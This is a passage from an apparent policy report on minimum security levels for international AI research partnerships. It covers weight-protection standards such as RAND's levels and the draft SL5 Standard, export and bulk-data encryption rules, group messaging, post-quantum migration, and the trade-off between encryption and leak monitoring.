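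The scale is less exact than it looks. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a government that required SL4 in a partnership agreement would still have to decide what counted as proof of meeting it.

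RAND's experts judged what each class of attacker could do in 2024, but attackers' capabilities are changing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* predicts that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If an AI agent can do the work of several skilled people, someone with $10,000 may now manage attacks that once required a criminal syndicate. Reviewers should therefore test a partner against what attackers can do on the day of the review, even if the partner has every measure on the 2024 list.

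### Separate levels for code and research ideas

RAND designed its original security levels for model weights, which are large files that an owner can store securely. Research ideas are much harder to contain because someone can pass one on in a short conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore set out a parallel scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five attackers. The main defence is to divide research into compartments so that few people know all of it. At ISL2, staff do this informally by telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments, sensitivity labels and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. ISL4 sets strict rules on foreign travel and allows remote work only from approved fixed locations. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected ideas and includes living quarters on site.

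Most international research could not continue in anything like its usual form under ISL4, because much of the work is exchanging ideas across borders. However, an organisation can set the security levels for its weights and its ideas separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. That combination would suit many partnerships, as long as the owner accepts that a capable spy will probably learn the methods.

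### What the SL5 Standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft numbered version 0.1, is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level, SL5, into rules. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5.

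The draft is voluntary and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, and adds stricter instructions to selected controls.

The design places small isolated networks, called Weight Enclaves, inside a larger network called the SL5 Network. The SL5 Network can link several sites but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The enclaves hold the most sensitive models and any machine that works directly on their weights. Researchers can try out new code in confined parts of the outer network, but they cannot program interactively inside an enclave. Every program needs testing and a cryptographic signature before it runs there.

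*Facilities.* All of this equipment must be in "Red Zones", built to rules that US intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles sound and blocks radio signals. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned, as are windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone slipping in behind them. Racks that hold the protected models need shielding that cuts electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, because a spy could otherwise learn something from the signals computers give off.

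The company's own security chief, or a site security manager, certifies the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification gives any real assurance. The problem is worse in a partnership, because the owner would rely on a certificate from a foreign partner's employee unless it sent its own inspectors.

The company assigns every staff post one of five sensitivity levels, and everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews the candidate and referees. It screens people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Two people must approve important operations on the weights.

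Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company's vetting can reliably catch a planted agent, because the company cannot search government intelligence files. They also have not decided how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices, which is one of the draft's largest gaps for an international partnership.

*Network encryptors.* Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If one device has a flaw or a back door, the other should still protect the data. Each device must use modules validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Even with these measures, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance links can withstand a top state attacker.

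Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, so an intruder who controlled all the software inside still could not send the model weights out quickly.

### How a bandwidth limit protects weights

This defence works because models are far larger than the answers people need from them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, similarly says that weights are too large for anyone to memorise or read out over the telephone.

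A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the shortest time a thief would need to send it out. Thieves may compress the weights and accept a somewhat worse model, so the last column shows the time for a copy a quarter of the size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
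|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 0.5 megabits per second | About a year | About three months |

At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the weights in under half an hour, possibly before a security team could respond. At 100 megabits per second, copying would take a day or two, so a theft that began on a Friday evening could finish before Monday. On the slowest connection, the team would have months to notice the theft, and the owner may have replaced the model by then.

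The slowest connection, at half a megabit (62,500 bytes) per second, can send about 250 people some 40 words a second each. That would be enough for a research team, but a public service with millions of users would need far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers and summarising results inside the enclave. They have not yet set a speed limit.

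RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Judging by the figures above, both could be right about different uses. A limit suits a closed project with a few hundred users far better than a commercial product. It does not protect a research idea that fits in a short message, and it cannot stop somebody from carrying out a disk, so the draft's requirement for guarded doors is also necessary.

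### One building per enclave

Under the draft, each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility. An organisation may have several enclaves in different places, but it cannot connect them directly by network. Any transfer above the bandwidth limit must use encrypted physical media, such as a disk carried by a courier.

Using a courier is a small inconvenience for a single delivery. A two-terabyte disk sent by next-day courier arrives sooner than the same data sent over a 100-megabit-per-second line. Partners in different countries could therefore each hold a copy, if export rules allowed it and both had suitable buildings.

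Joint training is much harder because the processors training a model usually exchange updates every few seconds, too often for a courier to carry them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across distant sites may be impossible under their rule. They suggest a speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day. Unless that works, a British and a Canadian laboratory that wanted to train a model together at SL5 would have to do it in one building in one country.

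The partner without the building could still take part by setting up its own Red Zone and connecting to the outer network through the paired encryptors. Its researchers could then send experiments to the enclave and receive results, but they could not log in from a university office or from home because the network has no outside connection.

### Ordinary standards and whom they bind

Few research partners will need anything like SL5. Most will deal with more ordinary standards, which differ in what they cover and are often binding only if a contract requires them.

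The standard with the most legal force is NIST SP 800-171, a list of roughly a hundred requirements for organisations outside the US government that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information. US defence contractors and their subcontractors, including foreign ones, must follow it when they handle such information. A university that does open research without this information usually does not have to. RAND includes SP 800-171 or an equivalent among its SL3 measures, so a partner that complies has completed only part of SL3.

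ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation assesses its own risks, chooses controls to deal with them and can hire an outside body to certify the result. The standard is voluntary, though customers often insist on it. It is weak as a minimum security level because the organisation decides which systems the certificate covers and how much risk to accept. A university's certificate may cover its payroll system but not the cluster where the model will run, so reviewers should read the scope before relying on it.

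NIST is also writing guidance specifically for AI. Its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular uses, such as generative AI and AI agents. A separate draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers access, management, computation and storage within the computing environment, but leaves buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to related work. The draft is meant to inform later guidelines, so partners cannot yet meaningfully comply with it.

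The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a specification for platforms that host AI applications. It covers the protection of models, datasets, training and day-to-day use, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. A European consortium may find it easier to adopt than an American document.

| Standard | What it covers | Whom it binds |
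|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-171 | Sensitive unclassified federal information held outside government | US defence contractors that handle it, and others whose federal agreements require it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's management of information security | Nobody by default; contracts may require it |
| COSAiS | Security controls for particular uses of AI | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST SP 800-239 (draft) | The computing environment of AI data centres | Nobody; voluntary outside the US government |
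| ETSI TS 104 033 | Platforms that host AI applications | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| SL5 Standard 0.1 | Long-term preparations against the most capable states | Nobody |

None of the general standards fits AI very well. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that monitoring tools that work on office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI centre, and that standards for unclassified sites rarely recommend adequate control of stray electromagnetic signals. For now, it recommends adding AI-specific rules to a proven baseline, as Thiergart and colleagues did in their draft.

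### What AI companies have promised

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage severe risks, including the theft of weights, but these frameworks are a weak guarantee for a partner that relies on them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so all twelve could have scored substantially higher by adopting commitments that competitors had already made.

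The scores cover risk management as a whole and measure written promises, so a company could protect its weights better than its score suggests. The vague wording is a more serious problem for a partner. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show that the company has broken a promise.

Nevo found companies' security commitments similarly weak. In the version of its framework that he examined, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security commitments, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these frameworks, so later versions may contain stronger commitments.

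The frameworks have some legal force. Developers can use theirs to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A partner that needs a particular protection should put it in the contract, specifying the level and date and giving the partner the right to see the test results.

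### A tiered minimum

No government or standards body has set minimum security levels for international AI partnerships. The tiers below combine RAND's levels, the draft SL5 Standard and the review practices described earlier.

| Shared asset | Minimum level | Checks before sharing | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research that the partners will publish | SL1 | The partner's signed statement that it uses multi-factor login, software updates and backups | When the project is renewed |
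| Unreleased data and code | SL2 and ISL2 | An outside review of the systems the project will use; a list of everyone with access | Every year |
| Weights of a capable model | SL3 | SP 800-171 or an equivalent; a break-in test that includes a simulated insider; a record of every copy | Every year, and before a stronger model arrives |
| Weights of a frontier model | SL4, with a plan for SL5 | Attempts to extract the weights; inspection of the building; staff vetting; government advice on state attackers | Every six months, and before each new model |

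A frontier model here is one that matches or exceeds the best available at the time. A capable model is an older or smaller one that its owner has not released and whose theft would still do real damage. A model can move down a tier as the field advances, or to the bottom tier once its owner publishes the weights.

The minimum for a frontier model is SL4 because RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, and a minimum that nobody can meet would amount to a ban on sharing. A leading state that made the theft a top priority might well succeed against SL4. Owners should therefore keep frontier weights in as few places as possible and be very reluctant to send a copy to any partner, even a friendly one.

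Yearly reviews match the interval NIST suggests for funded projects. The six-month interval is a judgement based on how quickly models and attackers are improving, and no study shows that it is right. Staff with access to frontier weights should be screened again at least every 13 months, as in the SL5 draft. The law may require more protection for some data, such as medical records, than the table specifies.

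The security level a partner needs depends on what it holds. A foreign university that received a frontier model's weights for testing would need SL4, which hardly any university could afford. If it used a monitored account instead, it would hold only prompts, answers and its own findings. SL2 would then usually be enough, and an outside firm could check compliance in weeks.

### Testing the tiers on an allied frontier project

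The hardest case for a minimum security level is a partnership to build a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes such a partnership, led by the United States, with leading Western AI companies and allies such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. The partners would share the cost of very large computing clusters, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The clusters would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, computer and personnel security.

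One objection is that each additional country gives spies another way in. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who passed secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. But several other atomic spies were Americans, so excluding foreigners would have stopped only some of the leaks. Belfield also replies that the United States already shares highly sensitive intelligence and military technology with its allies. He expects an allied project to be less secure than a purely national one but more secure than a private company. This is his own judgement, but it is plausible if he was right that no AI company met even SL3 in 2024.

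The opposite objection is that security at this level would exclude most of the partners. Many government facilities require staff to be citizens, and some require them to have been born in the country. Clearance can involve questions about money, drugs and sex, as well as limits on foreign travel. Belfield expects such rules to make hiring harder and slow research. A private company in the United States could not lawfully reject people for being foreign unless the government required it. Leading AI laboratories recruit from all over the world, so the project might lose some of the people it was set up to bring together.

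Governments could recognise one another's clearances, as close intelligence partners do to some extent. This would work best for Britain, Canada and Australia, which are in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. It would be harder for Taiwan, which is outside both that alliance and NATO but makes chips essential to the project.

The project could also let most partners use the model without giving them its weights. Belfield suggests that users in every participating country could send requests to a central service. This fits the tiers well at SL4, because the users would need only SL2. It does not fit SL5 as Thiergart and colleagues have drafted it, because their draft allows the network no outside connections. RAND also thought more research was needed before anyone could run a public service at SL5. The project would have to choose between wide access and the highest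 level of security, or keep its strongest model on the closed network and offer the partners a weaker one.

Belfield's other option is to send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it locally. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to power stations under inspection. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike fuel, can be copied. Every licensed organisation would need a site at SL4 or above, and the project would be only as secure as the least secure site. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. A site that only runs a finished model would cost less, but smaller allies might still be unable to afford one.

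The draft SL5 Standard contains a more modest arrangement that could keep most partners involved. A researcher abroad could write code for an experiment on the weights and send it to the host, whose staff would test it, sign it and run it inside the enclave. The researcher would get back the results, which are usually small enough to fit within the bandwidth limit. Work that now takes an afternoon might take a week, and researchers would have to trust the host with their ideas, since it would see every experiment before it ran. Many research groups would probably accept those terms for a frontier model if the alternative was no access.

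## End-to-end encryption of files and messages between partners

Even if both partners' computers meet a minimum standard, the files and messages sent between them also need protection. How well encryption protects them depends on who else can decrypt them, which a rule to encrypt everything would not specify. Two American export rules define end-to-end encryption precisely enough for partners to copy the definition into a contract. A separate rule on bulk personal data makes encryption a condition of some deals.

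### The definition in US export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. Section 734.18 of its regulations, BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, covers sending, taking or storing technology and software under four conditions:

1. The material is unclassified.
2. The sender protects it with end-to-end encryption.
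3. The encryption complies with the US standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, and the sender manages the keys in line with NIST guidance. Other means that are "equally or more effective" also count.
4. Nobody intentionally stores the material in a country in Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China.

The second condition requires that the data stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party receive the means of decrypting it. Many file-sharing services fail both requirements because they encrypt a file on its way to their server, decrypt it there and store it under a key of their own. Such a service could truthfully advertise encryption "in transit and at rest", so a contract that requires only that would allow it.

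End-to-end encryption can start and end at each side's "in-country security boundary" instead of on a person's own machine, so a laboratory can encrypt files at a gateway as they leave its network if the gateway is in the same country as the sender. The sender and the recipient can also be the same person, which covers a researcher who keeps encrypted files on a foreign server.

Data that only pass through a country over the internet do not count as stored there. The word "intentionally" in the fourth condition may protect a sender whose cloud provider accidentally stores a copy in a prohibited country, but it is safer to specify in the contract which countries the data may be stored in.

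The State Department has a similar but stricter rule for technical data about weapons, eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* (22 CFR 120.54). Cryptography outside the FIPS standard must be at least comparable in strength to AES-128, a widely used cipher with 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys. The sender may not intentionally send the data to anyone in a proscribed country, or send them from one. The intended recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States or someone with authorisation to receive the data.

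Sending or storing a file under these conditions does not count as an export, but an unauthorised foreign partner is still not allowed to read it. A comparison of the two rules on JD Supra, a legal publisher, covers their provisions on "access information", such as keys and passwords. Under the Commerce rules, using a key to release technology to someone needs the same authorisation as exporting it to them. Handing over a key also needs authorisation if the sender knows that an unlicensed release will follow. The State Department requires authorisation whenever the key could let a foreign person read the data.

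An American laboratory can store controlled source code on a server in Germany without exporting it, if the code is encrypted end to end. The company running the server needs no licence to hold a file it cannot read. But if a German colleague receives the key and opens the file, the laboratory has released the code to a foreign person. The laboratory then needs a licence if emailing the code to that colleague would have needed one.

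### Encryption under the bulk-data rule

The Justice Department's bulk-data rule uses encryption quite differently. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts certain commercial deals that would give "countries of concern" or "covered persons" access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Covered persons include organisations based in those countries or with at least half their ownership there, and foreigners who mainly live there. The rule took effect on April 8, 2025, with further duties from October, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ/CISA finalize new rules regarding data transfers to countries of concern*.

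Training data may well fall into one of the data categories in the Department of Justice's Bulk Data Rule, but model weights do not. The thresholds include health data on 10,000 people and genomic data on more than 100, according to the University of California's *Compliance with the Department of Justice Bulk Data Rule* (2026). Encrypting the data does not avoid the rule, because officials decide whether a deal gives "access" without considering security measures.

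Encryption helps a restricted deal go ahead. Davis Polk's *DOJ finalizes rule restricting sensitive data transfers to countries of concern* explains that the rule prohibits investment, employment and vendor agreements, including those for cloud services, until the American side meets security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule bans outright deals that could give a covered person access to bulk human genomic and related data.

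CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) lets organisations combine methods, including encryption, removing identities and denying access, provided the combination "fully and effectively" prevents covered persons from reading the data. Organisations that use encryption must apply it to data in storage and on the network. If they use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, it must be version 1.2 or later. They must store the keys separately from the data and outside the countries of concern, and may not give covered persons access to them.

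Under the rule, a Chinese-owned cloud company could therefore store encrypted American health records, but its staff could not look at them. That might work for a storage contract but would be of little use to a research partner who needs to analyse the records.

| | Commerce export rule | State arms rule | Justice bulk-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Controlled technology and software | Military technical data | Large sets of Americans' sensitive data, and some government-related data |
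| Effect of adequate encryption | Sending or storing the data is not an export | Sending or storing the data is not an export | A restricted deal can go ahead if it meets the other requirements |
| Who must not have the keys | Third parties | Third parties | Covered persons |
| Limits on location | No intentional storage in arms-embargoed countries | No intentional sending to or storage in proscribed countries, and no sending from them | No keys in countries of concern |

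The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how a university might apply the bulk-data rule. It announced a review process on October 23, 2026, more than a year after the rule took effect, according to *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) in the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. UCLA's *Preventing Access to Americans’ Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* requires staff to get approval before any collaboration or data transfer involving a country of concern or a covered person, even if the data fall below the federal thresholds.

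That is broader than the federal rule because, as the University of California explains, the thresholds apply to everything a campus sends to the same recipient over 12 months. If one laboratory shares 6,000 patients' records with a company and another shares 5,000, the campus has crossed the 10,000 threshold without either laboratory knowing. The university's contracts with partners in other countries must also ban them from passing the data to a country of concern, and the university must report known or suspected breaches within 14 days.

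### Sending a 2 TB model file

The laws leave most of the technical procedure to the partners. Suppose a Canadian laboratory wants to send a British one a two-terabyte file of model weights. If the weights are controlled, it first gets any licence the recipient needs. A sound transfer would then go roughly like this:

1. *Identity check.* Each laboratory gets the other's public signing key and confirms it by a second route, preferably in person. Otherwise an attacker on the line could give each side a false key, read everything and pass it on.
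2. *Key agreement.* The two systems exchange signed messages and use temporary keys to work out a shared secret. Someone who records the messages cannot calculate the secret from them with an ordinary computer.
3. *A fresh data key.* The sender generates a random 256-bit key for this file alone and encrypts it with a key derived from the shared secret. If the data key leaks, it exposes only one file.
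4. *Encryption in blocks.* The sender's software splits the file into blocks and encrypts each one with the data key.
5. *Hash and signature.* The sender computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the hash along with the model's name and version and the intended recipient.
6. *Decryption.* The British laboratory recovers the data key and decrypts the blocks on a machine inside its own security boundary. It checks the signature and the hash before anyone loads the model, since an altered file could contain a model with hidden faults.
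7. *Logging.* Both sides record who approved the transfer, when it happened, the file's hash and where the new copy is. They do not record the key.
8. *Key destruction.* Both sides delete the shared secret and the data key. The British laboratory keeps its copy encrypted under a storage key of its own.

The fourth step commonly uses AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which hides the data and detects changes to them. A single GCM operation can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte file must be split into at least 30 blocks. Smaller blocks are more practical because the sender has less to resend if one is damaged. At 64 megabytes each, the file would have 31,250 blocks.

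Every block needs a different starting value, called a nonce. If the software repeats a nonce under the same key, an eavesdropper may learn about the contents of both blocks and be able to forge others. The software should also number the blocks and mark the last one, so that nobody can reorder them or cut the file short. GCM usually adds a 16-byte check value to each block, only half a megabyte for the whole file.

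Deleting the keys in the last step protects against someone who recorded the transfer and breaks into one of the laboratories a year later. It does not protect the decrypted copy, which the British laboratory can still use or lose.

Encryption takes little of the total time. The speed test included in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, typically measures a few gigabytes a second per core for AES-256-GCM on recent server processors. The following times use round figures, and particular machines may be considerably faster or slower.

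| Task | Typical speed | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| AES-256-GCM on one core with AES instructions | 3 GB per second | 11 minutes |
| AES-256-GCM on one core without them | 0.2 GB per second | 2.8 hours |
| SHA-256 hash on one core with SHA instructions | 1.5 GB per second | 22 minutes |
| Sending over a 10-gigabit-per-second line | 1.25 GB per second | 27 minutes |
| Sending over a 1-gigabit-per-second line | 0.125 GB per second | 4.4 hours |

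The software can encrypt some blocks while it sends others, and it can split the encryption across several processor cores. On most connections, the network would still be the slowest part. Staff may well need more time to confirm keys and approve the transfer than the computers need to process it, especially the first time two laboratories work together.

### Adding and removing people from a group

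A project also needs encrypted group messaging that allows for people joining and leaving. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published Messaging Layer Security (MLS) in 2023 for this purpose. MLS can handle groups of thousands.

MLS arranges the members' devices at the ends of a tree's branches. Each fork can have a key pair, and only the devices below it have the private key. Every device in the group is below the top of the tree, so they all share the secret there and derive message keys from it.

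To add someone, a member's software encrypts the new group secret with the newcomer's public key. The newcomer can read messages from then on but cannot work out the earlier keys. Partners who want a new colleague to see old discussions have to send those separately.

Suppose a project with 1,000 devices removes a departing student. Another member's software discards the keys at every fork above the student's device in the key tree, because the student knew them. It then creates new secrets on its own path to the top of the tree and encrypts them for the other branches, leaving the student out. In a full tree this takes fewer than 20 encryptions, compared with 999 if it sent a new key to each remaining device separately. The student cannot calculate the new group secret and so cannot read later messages.

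A student who is removed from a project's encrypted chat can still keep everything they read before leaving. Well-designed software deletes old message keys after use, but it cannot delete screenshots, copied files or what the student remembers. Removing the student from the chat also doesn't close their account on the project's file server. The project has to close that account separately, and may need to re-encrypt shared files if the student has the keys to them.

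People who leave a project should be removed from its encrypted group quickly, because they keep their access until someone's software sends the change to the group. CISA's requirements for bulk data call for organisations to revoke access promptly when someone leaves or changes role, for example on the day of departure. The same deadline would suit a research group, but a university may not learn that a partner's employee has resigned unless the contract requires the partner to report it.

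MLS also relies on a separate service to confirm which keys belong to whom. If the service's operator is dishonest or an attacker controls it, the service could confirm an impostor's keys as genuine. Members of a sensitive group should be able to see the full list of devices and confirm new ones through a separate channel.

### What counts as approved cryptography

Governments usually approve cryptography by choosing the algorithms and then testing the *modules*, the software or hardware that runs them. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the main testing programme, the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, and independent laboratories do the tests. Validation matters to federal agencies because NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as "unprotected plaintext".

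The current standard for cryptographic modules is FIPS 140-3. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, could remain active until September 21, 2026, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. The same page schedules their move to the historical list for September 22, while *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives September 21, a difference that should rarely matter. NIST still supports buying and using the older modules for existing systems, but a new partnership should ask for FIPS 140-3.

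The retirement probably does not end the export exemption for partners with older equipment. The Commerce and State rules accept modules "compliant" with FIPS 140-2 or its successors, without mentioning an active certificate, and also accept other cryptography of adequate strength. A partner that relies on an old module would still be wise to get legal advice, because it may have to show that the module is strong enough.

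A certificate also covers less than many buyers assume. NIST's certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, used by software written in Go, runs until November 12, 2031, but does not assure the security of keys loaded from outside the module. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) adds that validation does not cover the surrounding application or the people who manage the keys.

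The module may not be running in its approved configuration. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled key-storage devices from one large vendor turn FIPS mode off. This is one person's second-hand estimate, but a reviewer can easily check whether FIPS mode is on.

### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted transfer today and wait for a quantum computer able to break it. The weak point in the model transfer is the key agreement in the second step. Most systems have used RSA or elliptic curves for this, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. The eavesdropper could then recover the data key and decrypt the file. Cryptographers expect AES-256 itself to remain secure.

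No such computer exists yet. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that one could arrive within about five years.

The threat of someone recording encrypted files and decrypting them years later is less serious for model weights than for some other secrets. A thief who recorded a frontier model in 2026 and decrypted it in 2031 would have a five-year-old model, which might be worth very little. Genomic data and the identities of confidential sources would still be sensitive. So would a model with an unusual dangerous capability, if nobody had published anything similar by then.

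In 2024, NIST standardised post-quantum algorithms, including ML-KEM (FIPS 203) for establishing shared keys and ML-DSA (FIPS 204) for signatures. Key establishment is more urgent because an attacker could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. Forging a signature would require a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so transfers that both sides have already verified are safe from later forgery.

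Partners can also combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. Coker notes that such hybrids need more computing power, but the increase matters little for large files. One ML-KEM exchange at a common setting adds about 2.3 kilobytes to a two-terabyte transfer and typically takes less than a millisecond of computing. The added complexity is a better reason for caution, because a software mistake could introduce a new flaw.

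The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a proposed procurement rule by December 19, 2026, that would require covered contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Procurement rules govern contracts rather than grants, so a university with only grant funding might not be covered.

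NIST followed in October with *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the guidance deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030 and confirms a route to FIPS validation for hybrid key exchange. NIST will disallow the older methods after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Coker gives milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and Britain.

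A partnership that demands both post-quantum algorithms and FIPS validation has few products to choose from. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA in December 2026, and only 13 covered both. OpenSSL released these algorithms in April 2025 but did not receive a certificate covering them until November 2026. Each vendor must then build the validated version into its product. Hurst also warns that one program can contain several copies of OpenSSL, so updating the copy on the server may not change the one that encrypts the file.

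For a partnership starting now, the best requirement is probably hybrid key agreement for anything that must stay secret beyond 2030, using a validated module where one is available. Requiring validation without exceptions could keep some partners on older cryptography for longer.

### What encrypted transfer does not protect

End-to-end encryption protects data between two endpoints, so attackers target the endpoints, where they can steal the key or copy the decrypted weights. Confidential computing is designed to protect a model while it runs.

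Encryption can limit how many insiders can read a file, provided the project gives keys only to those who need them. If all 200 members of a project hold keys to the model weights, encryption does not protect the weights from any of them.

Encryption also leaves *metadata* visible, such as who contacted whom, when, and how much they sent. A two-terabyte transfer from an AI company to a government testing institute could reveal that a large new model is about to be released. Padding files and sending data on a fixed schedule can hide some of this, but doing so adds traffic.

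Cloud services can weaken end-to-end encryption if they hold the keys. Many offer "customer-managed" keys, which let the customer decide when to use or delete a key, but the provider's equipment still stores the key and decrypts the data. Whether that gives the provider the "means of decryption" under the export rules may depend on the details. Partners can avoid this uncertainty by encrypting files before uploading them, with keys the provider never receives. The provider then has no key to surrender if a government demands one, though the partners themselves may still have to comply.

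### Encryption can hide a leak

The most serious objection to mandatory end-to-end encryption is that it also hides the contents of transfers from the people trying to stop leaks. Many organisations scan outgoing traffic for sensitive material with data loss prevention software, which cannot read a properly encrypted file. An insider could send the weights to an accomplice through the project's approved system, and the contents would look no different from those of a legitimate transfer.

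CISA requires both encryption and monitoring. Organisations must keep security logs, including data loss prevention events, for at least 12 months, but CISA leaves them to work out how to get useful information from monitoring when the data is encrypted.

An institution can inspect files on the user's computer before they are encrypted. This keeps the connection encrypted from end to end and can block a suspicious file before it leaves. But the inspection software can read everything on the machine, so a flaw in it would be very useful to a spy. Researchers also lose some privacy, and an insider may be able to avoid inspection by using an unmonitored device. A foreign university would probably refuse to install another country's monitoring software on its staff's computers.

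The project could instead keep a copy of the keys so that security staff can decrypt and examine traffic. This catches more, including messages from devices without inspection software, but anyone who breaks into the key store can read everything too. The project could also lose the export exemption, because a central office serving ten universities looks very much like a third party with the means of decryption.

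Each laboratory can run its own gateway at an in-country security boundary, so that outgoing files can be checked without giving an outside body a key. The gateway checks each file and then encrypts it for the recipient's gateway, and the file stays encrypted between the two boundaries. However, data are readable inside each laboratory's network, where an intruder may find them. Each partner must also trust the others to inspect their own traffic honestly.

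Logging intrudes least on researchers because the project can record a file's sender, recipient, size and time without opening it. The project can then compare each large transfer with a list of approved ones. This works fairly well for model weights because a two-terabyte transfer is hard to disguise, though a patient insider could send small pieces over several months. Logs do little to protect research ideas, which fit in a short message, and an investigator may find the log entry only after the idea has leaked.

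Projects with the most to lose can use different rules for different material. Nobody needs a private channel to send frontier weights, so every transfer can require approval from two people and pass through a gateway that inspects it. For researchers' everyday messages, a better compromise is end-to-end encryption on the project's own devices, with logs but no routine reading of content. This would miss some leaks of ideas, but a central system that could read every message would let a spy steal them all from one place.

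## Protecting data and models during joint computation

End-to-end encryption cannot protect joint computation, because a computer normally has to decrypt the data and the model's weights before it can train or run the model. Suppose a Canadian hospital supplies patient records, a British company supplies a model and a German computing centre supplies the machines. While the job runs, the centre's operators, or anyone who had broken into its systems, could copy both the records and the weights.

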